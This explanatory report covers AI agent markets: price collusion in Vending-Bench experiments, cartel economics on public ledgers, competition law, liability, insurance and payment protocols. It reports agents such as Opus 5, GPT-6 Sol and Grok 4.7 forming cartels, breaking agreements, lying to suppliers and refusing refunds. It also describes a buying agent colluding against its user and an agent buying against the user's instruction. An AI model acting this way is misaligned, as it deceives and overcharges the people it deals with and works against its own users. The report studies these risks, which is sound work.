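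Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused Sol of manipulation, then matched Sol's $2.14 price. Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified for breaking their agreement, which Sol had broken first. According to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), management replied to every message that it might or might not take action, and it never did. A permissionless market has no management to receive such complaints.

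According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two, and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, broke one. Opus 5 withdrew from one deal with Kimi K3 and didn't mention it for a week, during which Kimi K3 faced low prices from both rivals. Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, which would have let it control their prices without an agreement between equals.

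The cartels were unstable but still harmful. Customers paid more while an agreement held, and the agents kept proposing new ones.

#### The newest models

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers the September round. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, but its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with an average of $10,530, about $2,400 more than either rival.

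All three models still lied. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor's prices were about 21% lower than what it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals. It also refused most refund requests, and Opus 5.5 refused some. Opus 4.6 had earlier promised refunds and not paid them.

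The change is encouraging for anyone worried about cartels, but it isn't evidence for market-driven alignment. The game's incentives were much the same in July and September, but the models were different, and Opus 5.5 most likely refused because of how Anthropic trained it. An operator who wants a cartel can choose another model. Four games is also a small sample, and an agent that refuses to join a cartel can still collude tacitly.

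### Why some agents collude and others go bankrupt

In Karten and colleagues' price-war simulation, most shops run by Gemini 3 Flash undercut one another into bankruptcy, which seems to contradict these results. The theory could explain the difference in several ways.

Karten and colleagues' simulation had five shops, which need a discount factor of at least 0.8 to sustain collusion, and the shops couldn't send messages. Each shop saw only a random sample of its rivals' prices from the day before, so a shop that lost its customers might not see who had undercut it. The products were identical and customers always bought from the cheapest shop they saw, whereas in Calvano and colleagues' market a slightly cheaper seller took only some of the customers. A shop that sold nothing also went bankrupt too soon to benefit from being patient.

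The outcome also depends on which model runs the shops. Under the same rules, shops run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 settled on a price well above their costs, which may be mild tacit collusion. When the researchers told shops to keep prices above cost, the markets that survived had average prices between $1.45 and $2.69. A customer can't easily tell whether such a price just keeps the shops in business or earns them excess profit.

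These experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion (2026)* also points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real providers differ in how much they value the future. Suppose two auditors share the market equally, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other, which is about to retire, with 0.3. The second will undercut however patient the first is. The first could offer a larger share, but the second would need at least 70% of the profit to keep colluding, and the two would have to find that split without an agreement.

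### What public ledgers change

*Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2019) argues that blockchains can both help and harm competition. Smart contracts let an unknown newcomer make believable promises, such as an automatic refund if it fails to deliver, which makes it easier to enter a market. But the computers that maintain a shared ledger need some information about its transactions, and sellers that see this information can use it to check whether members of a cartel are keeping to their agreement.

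The two auditors described earlier share ten customers a day. If sales are private, an auditor that gets only two customers one day can't tell whether it was unlucky or its rival secretly offered a discount. If both use x402 on a public blockchain, each can look up how many payments its rival received and for how much. It can see within seconds that its rival accepted $12 when the agreed price was $13.90. They no longer need to start price wars after unlucky days, and they can punish real cheating almost immediately.

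Cong and He suggest keeping the people who trade on a blockchain separate from those who maintain its records, so that sellers can't use the records to collude against buyers. This works only if outsiders can't read the records, but anyone can read them on Ethereum or Base.

Cartel members can still hide discounts. The ledger doesn't show what each payment was for, so a provider could charge $13.90 and do extra work for free. It could also refund $2 from an unrelated wallet. Both tricks take effort and require a buyer who will keep quiet.

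#### A cartel in code

Courts don't enforce cartel agreements, so members have had to rely on threats. A smart contract can enforce such an agreement without a court. Each member would lock up a deposit, and the contract would transfer it to the others if that member's wallet accepted a payment below the agreed price.

Suppose ten providers share ten audits a day at $13.90 each, so each provider makes a profit of $5.90 a day. A provider that undercuts the others for a day makes $58.90. If the contract takes at least $53 from any provider that undercuts, doing so for a day isn't profitable, even for a provider that ignores future profits. The condition on the discount factor then no longer applies, and the cartel can include providers that are about to retire.

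The contract has the same weakness as reputation systems. A member can open a second wallet and sell at $12 under a new name, and the contract could not link the two wallets. The contract also sits on a public ledger, where competition authorities can read it, and it would be unusually good evidence of collusion.

Agents could also make their prices depend on one another's code. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2004 result by computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that programs able to read one another's code can cooperate even in a game they play only once. For instance, two sellers could each publish a program that charges $13.90 if the other seller's program is identical, and $8 otherwise. Neither gains by switching to different code, because the other would then charge $8. Sellers could do this today with smart contracts, whose code is public. An operator would find it much harder to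 prove what a language model will do.

### Providers built on the same model

Hundreds of providers may run on a few AI models. Two copies of one model, given similar instructions and the same market data, will often choose similar prices. If the model tends to start with a high price and wait, all the providers using it will do so without needing to communicate. Each agent might also reason that its rivals will reach the same conclusion it does, so cutting its price would only lead everyone to cut theirs.

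The company that sells the model could benefit from collusion between agents. Hadfield and Koh describe "backdoor collusion", in which a supplier sells agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level. Providers would pay more for such an agent if their rivals used it too. The supplier wouldn't need to ask anyone to collude, and the provider might know only that the agent is profitable.

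Sharing a model doesn't always raise prices, though. In each of Karten and colleagues' markets, all five shops ran on the same model, and most of the Gemini shops went bankrupt. Providers that use the same model share its tendencies, whether cautious or aggressive.

A market can also have less competition than it appears to. One operator can list ten audit agents under unconnected names, all at $13.90, with no need for collusion because they have the same owner. A buying agent that collects the ten quotes would treat them as coming from ten competitors.

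### When the buying agent colludes with the provider

A buying agent can also collude with a provider against its own user. It could pay $13.90 for the $10 audit and split the extra $3.90 with the provider. The user still gains 10 cents, so the purchase looks worthwhile, and the provider and buying agent together control almost everything the user sees. Escrow doesn't help, because the buying agent approves the job or accepts the evaluator's approval. It can then post a rating of 100.

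A shopping agent and a merchant agent may also run on the same model. *How language model agents reshape price competition (2026)* cites Anthropic's blueprint for building both kinds of agent with Claude. Copies of one model on opposite sides of a deal may bargain less hard than unrelated models would, or more easily reach an understanding that their users wouldn't like. The pricing experiments don't test this, because they involve collusion only between sellers.

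The public ledger helps the user here, because a second agent could look up what other buyers paid the same provider and notice that they paid $10. The provider could prevent this comparison by using a separate wallet for inflated sales. A user could also ask another agent for a quote before approving large purchases, which would work better if that agent came from a different operator.

### Market rules that make collusion harder

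Buyers can weaken a cartel by ordering less often and in larger quantities. In the table on price changes, providers that competed for customers every day could sustain a cartel of 43. If buyers pooled a month of orders and gave them all to the lowest bidder, a member that undercut the cartel would win a whole month's sales before the others could retaliate, and a cartel of more than two could not last. However, someone has to organise the pooling, and a buyer that needs an audit tomorrow can't wait for the next pooled order.

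A marketplace can also reward price cuts. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studied rules that show customers mainly the sellers that have lowered their prices. With Q-learning sellers, simple versions did not always prevent collusion. The most effective rules took account of past prices and favoured some sellers over others, so that the programs couldn't take turns at being cheapest. A company that runs a marketplace can impose such rules. In a permissionless market, buying agents would have to follow them voluntarily, and each would have an incentive to buy at the lowest current price instead.

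Removing the message channel would stop agents from colluding openly through it, but they could email one another instead, and Fish and colleagues' agents needed no messages to collude. Hiding rivals' prices from sellers would make it harder for colluding sellers to detect when one of them undercuts the others. But buyers need to see prices, and a seller can pose as a buyer.

*Collusion risks among AI reasoning agents justify certification requirements for making market decisions*, a position paper, proposes that agents be certified before they make market decisions. Testing before certification is more practical for AI agents than for people, since an authority can run the same agents through a thousand simulated markets. But an operator can change its agent's instructions afterwards, and small changes in wording moved prices in the GPT-4 experiment. A permissionless market also has nobody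 to check whether an agent is certified.

#### Detecting collusion from prices

Investigators can analyse years of payments on the same ledger that helps cartels police their members. They can test whether prices fall when computing gets cheaper, or whether a price cut sets off a short price war followed by a joint return to the old level. They can also look for prices that vary less than costs do.

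None of these patterns is conclusive. To judge whether a price of $10 is collusive, an investigator needs to know that an honest audit costs $8 and how large a premium is needed to sustain reputation, and both numbers are private or uncertain. Sellers that run on the same model may also change prices together because they make the same forecast. Statistics are therefore more useful for choosing which markets to investigate than for proving collusion.

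### Competition law and the need for an agreement

Competition law deals well with explicit collusion. Agents that agree by email to charge $2.15 have done what human cartels do, and the main legal question is whether their operators are responsible. Tacit collusion is harder to address because cartel law generally prohibits coordination between firms, not high prices themselves. The law is limited in this way because a court can order firms to stop meeting but can't sensibly order them to ignore one another's prices.

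| | What cartel law prohibits | Tacit collusion by independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | A "contract, combination or conspiracy" that restrains trade | Generally lawful |
| California | The same, with special rules on shared pricing algorithms | Generally lawful, but lawsuits are easier to start |
| European Union | Agreements and "concerted practices" | Generally lawful without contact or some other form of coordination |
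| United Kingdom | Agreements and concerted practices | Generally lawful, but the authority can change how the market works |

#### United States

The US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful" in *Brooke Group* (1993). In *Twombly* (2007), it held that a lawsuit can't proceed on parallel behaviour alone, and that the complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. If two agents separately learn to charge $13.90, their matching prices don't meet that requirement.

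Shared software makes the question harder. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court found that competing Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. On appeal, the customers who sued no longer argued that the hotels had agreed with one another. The case against RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords, was stronger because the landlords gave the company private data. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement that would limit how RealPage uses such data.

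California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. An AI model that many providers use to study rivals' prices might fit the definition. But a provider breaks neither rule if it follows the model's advice freely and has no agreement with its rivals.

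AB 325 probably matters more for how lawsuits begin. A complaint under California's competition statute now only has to make an agreement plausible, and need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Customers could therefore more easily reach the stage where they can demand the instructions that operators gave their agents. They would still have to prove an agreement to win.

#### European Union and United Kingdom

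EU law also covers concerted practices, in which firms stop short of a full agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition. The EU's Court of Justice still allows firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. *Eturas* (2016) concerned travel agencies that shared a booking system, whose administrator had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that an agency that knew of the message and didn't object could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice. By the same reasoning, a provider might be liable if a marketplace announced a minimum price and the provider's operator read the announcement and carried on without objecting.

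Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't avoid responsibility by blaming its pricing algorithm, which is treated like an employee working under the firm's direction. The firms behind the agents are therefore responsible for the $2.15 emails, but the guidelines don't make independent price-matching a concerted practice.

British law has a similar prohibition. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, a seller of posters on Amazon, for agreeing with a rival not to undercut it. Trod had used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The authority's power to order changes after a market investigation suits tacit collusion better, because it can be used when a market isn't working well for customers, even if no firm has broken the law. The authority could, for example, require a marketplace to stop showing sellers one another's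 prices in real time. Germany gave its competition authority a comparable power in 2023.

The authority could send such an order to a company that runs a marketplace's website or catalogue, but not to a smart contract that nobody can change.

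## Legal liability for what an agent does

Customers who want compensation face the same obstacle as a competition authority, because a court can order a person or a company to pay damages, but not a wallet or a smart contract. A restaurant that gives people food poisoning loses bookings, and its customers can also find out who owns it, sue, and collect from its bank account or its insurer.

Courts are most useful where reputation is weakest. A seller who is about to retire has no future business to lose, but may still have a house and savings. A court can act on harm discovered six months after the sale and can compensate someone who was never a customer. It also bases damages on the harm done. When a customer leaves over a fake audit, the seller loses only the $2 profit on each honest audit that customer would have bought, even if the fake one cost the customer $5,000.

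### A registered name and an accountable operator

An ERC-8004 entry gives the victim of a fake audit an ID number, a wallet address and a description that the operator wrote. To sue, the victim needs the operator's legal name, an address to send the papers to, and a court with authority over the operator. Without these, the victim cannot claim damages or make the operator hand over the agent's instructions and logs, which might prove that the audit was fake. Police also have nobody to prosecute unless they can identify the operator.

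An AI agent can't be liable in its operator's place, because no major legal system treats it as a person. It can't owe money, and whatever is in its wallet belongs to someone else. Investigators can sometimes identify the owner. If the operator moved the agent's earnings to an exchange that checks customers' identities, a court can order the exchange to name the account holder. Seeking such an order is worthwhile for a theft of $5 million, but not for one bad audit.

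### Providers that can't pay

Finding the operator doesn't help much if the operator has no money. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a party tends to take too little care. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat an accident as if it cost $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

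In Shavell's model, care is costly but makes an accident less likely. The best level of care x for everyone together minimises

x + p(x) × L,

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and L is the loss it causes. If the injurer's assets y are smaller than L, and the injurer cares only about the average outcome, it minimises x + p(x) × y instead. The smaller y is, the less care it takes.

Suppose a break-in costs the software firm $5,000, and the chance of a break-in is 0.40% after a fake audit and 0.12% after an honest one. An honest audit saves the firm $14 on average, which matches its value in the earlier examples. The provider's wallet holds $50, and the operator has nothing else that a court can reach. Suppose also that the law imposes strict liability, which means the provider must pay for every break-in, however careful it was.

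| What a court can collect | Average damages after an honest audit | Average damages after a fake audit | Provider's net gain from faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.06 | $0.20 | $6.86 |
| $2,500 | $3 | $10 | $0 |
| $5,000 or more | $6 | $20 | −$7 |

If a court can collect only $50, faking saves $7 in costs and adds an average of 14 cents in damages. Liability removes the gain only if a court can collect at least $2,500, assuming every victim sues and wins. If only half do, the court must be able to collect the full $5,000.

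The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes only careless providers pay. An honest auditor then owes nothing, and the assets needed to deter a fake fall to $1,750. But a court has to tell a careless audit from an unlucky one, which is as hard for a judge as for any other evaluator.

Shavell takes a party's assets as given, but an operator can choose how much to leave within a claimant's reach. It can empty the wallet every night, or put each agent in a separate company that owns almost nothing. A New York taxi owner did something similar in the 1960s, dividing his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) that this alone didn't make him personally liable.

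### What insurance or a guarantee would change

A provider with $50 has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for honest audits would cost about $6 per audit, and 99% of that would pay for damages the provider could never have paid on its own. So a law or a marketplace would have to require insurance.

Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the provider is. An insurer that could distinguish honest audits from fake ones would charge $6 for each honest audit and $20 for each fake one. Faking would then add $14 to the premium and save only $7, so it would no longer be profitable. If the insurer can't distinguish them, the premium is the same for both, so a provider that fakes an audit keeps the full $7 and no longer risks even its own $50. More people would then be harmed, although the insurance would compensate them.

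The market could instead require every provider to own $5,000. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such rules can keep out parties with few assets. An honest auditor might easily afford the $6 average cost of its mistakes without having $5,000 in the bank.

An operator could also guarantee its agents' debts. An operator with $100,000 and a thousand agents would then have a good reason to make all of them careful. But a guarantee from an anonymous operator or a company with no assets is worthless, so someone has to check who gave it. A deposit that the market can confiscate avoids this check, but the provider would have to lock up $2,500 to sell a $10 service.

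#### Insurance on sale in 2026

Some companies sell insurance for AI agents. The start-up AIUC has auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and its prices depend on how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). Armilla AI (2026) offers up to $25 million of cover per organisation, including for autonomous agents. Another start-up, Harbor, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026).

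AIUC's and Harbor's methods are meant to meet Shavell's condition that the insurer can observe how much care an operator takes. They also require the operator to let the insurer examine its business, so it cannot stay anonymous to the insurer.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most clients haven't checked theirs. Losses could also be correlated because so many agents depend on a few models, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. If hundreds of auditors use one model and it misses the same flaw everywhere, the claims will all arrive together. The report still describes cover in the billions as achievable by 2030, provided the industry coordinates.

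### The law at the end of 2026

#### Contracts

Existing law mostly treats an agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can be valid even if "electronic agents" made it, as long as their actions are legally attributable to the person it binds. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two such agents can form a contract that no human has reviewed. So if a buying agent agrees to pay $10 for an audit, its user generally owes the $10 and the provider's operator owes the audit.

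These laws are much older than language models, and they don't settle what happens when an agent does something its user never expected. Under an optional rule in a 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting, the other party can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A provider that tricked a buying agent into paying $10,000 for a $10 audit would have trouble keeping the money under this rule, but the model law has no force until a country adopts it.

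Businesses have had little success in avoiding liability by blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger incorrect advice that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and ordered the airline to compensate him.

#### Consumer protection in the UK

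A British business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, according to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may be ordered to compensate customers. Under the guidance, operators of agents that recommend deals should also disclose how they rank the results and any links with suppliers, which would include the commissions that some buying agents take.

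This law protects consumers, so it wouldn't help the software firm that bought a fake audit. The authority also has to find an operator before it can impose a fine.

#### Product liability in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new product liability law, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract. The rules cover products that first go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026.

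The directive would help someone who lost family photos because a defective commercial agent deleted them. It wouldn't help the software firm, because only natural persons can claim. They can claim only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The directive's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), also exclude purely economic losses, services as such and information. An audit report is probably a service or information. The directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business, which may include many of the skills on ClawHub.

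Open marketplaces could be affected by a rule that applies when a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU. The victim can ask a distributor to name either such a company or its own supplier, and the distributor becomes liable if it can't do so within a month. The same applies to an online platform that sells to consumers, if it leads them to believe that it supplies the product or controls the seller. Distributors and platforms covered by the rule therefore have a strong reason to find out who their sellers are.

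#### Blaming the AI in California

Since 1 January 2026, under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The victim of a bad audit might therefore sue the company that trained the model, which can probably afford to pay damages.

Baker Botts, an American law firm, calls the rule narrow. The victim still has to prove the case, and defendants can dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that someone else was more at fault. If the operator told its agent to fake audits, the developer has a good defence. In less clear cases, they may blame each other. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, an article in Insurance Business, predicts that developers will say the customer set the agent up wrongly.

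### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

A court that knows whom to hold responsible still needs evidence of what the user authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, aims to supply it. When the user won't be present for the purchase, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly as follows:

1. The buying agent proposes limits, such as a maximum price, and the user signs them on a screen that no AI model controls.
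2. The merchant signs a description of the order.
3. The agent signs its approval of the order and the payment, with a key that the user's signed limits name.
4. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code to check the order and the payment against the limits, and refuse if they don't match.
5. They return signed receipts.

In a dispute, anyone with these documents can check that they belong together and that nobody has altered them. Once checked, they are evidence of what the user and each company saw. But the specification leaves dispute resolution "outside the scope".

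An earlier version of AP2 covers cases where an agent buys something outside the user's signed limits. It lists the mismatch between the limits and the order as evidence, but doesn't specify who should pay. Each payment network sets its own liability rules.

The records can also leave out what the user told the agent. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The retailer has a valid order and the payment service has a valid charge, but only the agent's company has a record of the instruction not to buy.

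With AP2, the retailer should refuse the order if the user never signed anything. But suppose the user signed an authorisation that morning for shirts under $30, then changed their mind and told the agent only to look. If the agent ordered a shirt within that limit anyway, every signature would be valid and the documents would show an approved purchase. Luitel proposes tying each authorisation to one task and checking it before every action. AP2 already recommends that authorisations expire as soon as the task allows, which makes such a mix-up less likely.

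If the user paid by card, the card network's rules determine who loses the $30. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also includes a sample for x402, where no card network's rules apply and the facilitator can't reverse a payment. With x402, the user would bear the loss unless the seller agreed to a refund or a court ordered someone to pay.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep records of what they do. It would also have NIST identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent authority. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's and the payment service's records.

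### "Know your agent" checks

Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and some companies want a similar check for agents. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) summarises a proposal by Johnny Ayers, the head of the identity company Socure. A checker would establish who and what an agent is, confirm what it may do, keep someone accountable for its actions and monitor its behaviour. Socure would presumably gain business from these checks, but someone harmed by an agent would need most of them to sue.

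The checks bring back gatekeepers, because someone has to decide which documents are good enough and which agents to reject. AP2 is meant to let any compliant agent trade with any compliant merchant. But for the near future, the earlier version of AP2 relies on lists of approved agents that each company compiles by hand. No single company controls all the lists, but an agent that isn't on any of them can't buy much.

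Checks also cost money, and even a $10 check would have cost most of the sellers in Coinbase's catalogue for Base more than they had earned in total by June 2026. Some honest people don't have the required documents. The loss of privacy is worst on a public ledger, where anyone who learns which wallet belongs to a firm can see its past and future payments.

### The case for letting anyone in

Defenders of open entry can draw on a long tradition of arguments for anonymity. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), the programmer Eric Hughes defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world" and argued that an open society needs anonymous ways to pay. People buying medical or legal advice, for example, may have good reasons not to give their name.

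Gatekeepers and identity checks also have economic drawbacks. Newcomers make cartels harder to sustain, but a gatekeeper can keep newcomers out, charge them high fees or favour its own products. Gatekeepers also miss a lot, as ClawHub's operator did. Most payments between agents are for less than ten cents, so nobody would sue over them even if they knew whom to sue. Identity checks would burden all of this trade for the sake of the few cases worth taking to court.

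This argument is persuasive for data lookups but less so for a provider that fakes a million $10 audits. No single customer would sue over $10, but a regulator or a group of customers might sue over $10 million, though they would need to know who the provider is. Price is also a poor guide to the harm a service can do, since many of the skills used to steal from ClawHub's users were free.

### Partial solutions

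A marketplace could make verification optional. Providers that want to sell audits could prove who they are and show that they have insurance, while sellers of exchange rates could stay anonymous. Buyers would probably distrust any auditor that chose not to verify, so auditors might soon have to do it in practice. This pressure would come from customers, so it would exist only in trades where they cared about verification.

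Verification needn't make the operator's name public, because an intermediary could keep it sealed and release it only on a court order. Unlike the once-only names that Friedman and Resnick proposed, sealed names would let a victim sue. But operators would have to trust the intermediary to resist hackers and improper requests.

Buyers could also limit what unverified agents may handle. For similar reasons, European rules have let countries exempt prepaid cards of up to €150 from identity checks. A buying agent could refuse to deal with an unverified provider unless the worst plausible loss was below $50, which would allow most lookups and rule out the audit. The limit has to apply to the possible harm, including what the provider could do with any passwords or files it receives. It also has to apply to the total across all unverified providers, or an operator with a thousand identities could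 put $50,000 at risk.

The user's own software can enforce such a limit without a gatekeeper. But the limit doesn't protect people outside the trade. Someone who receives spam from an unverified agent never had the chance to refuse to deal with that agent, and a client who wants the spam sent may prefer a provider that nobody can identify.
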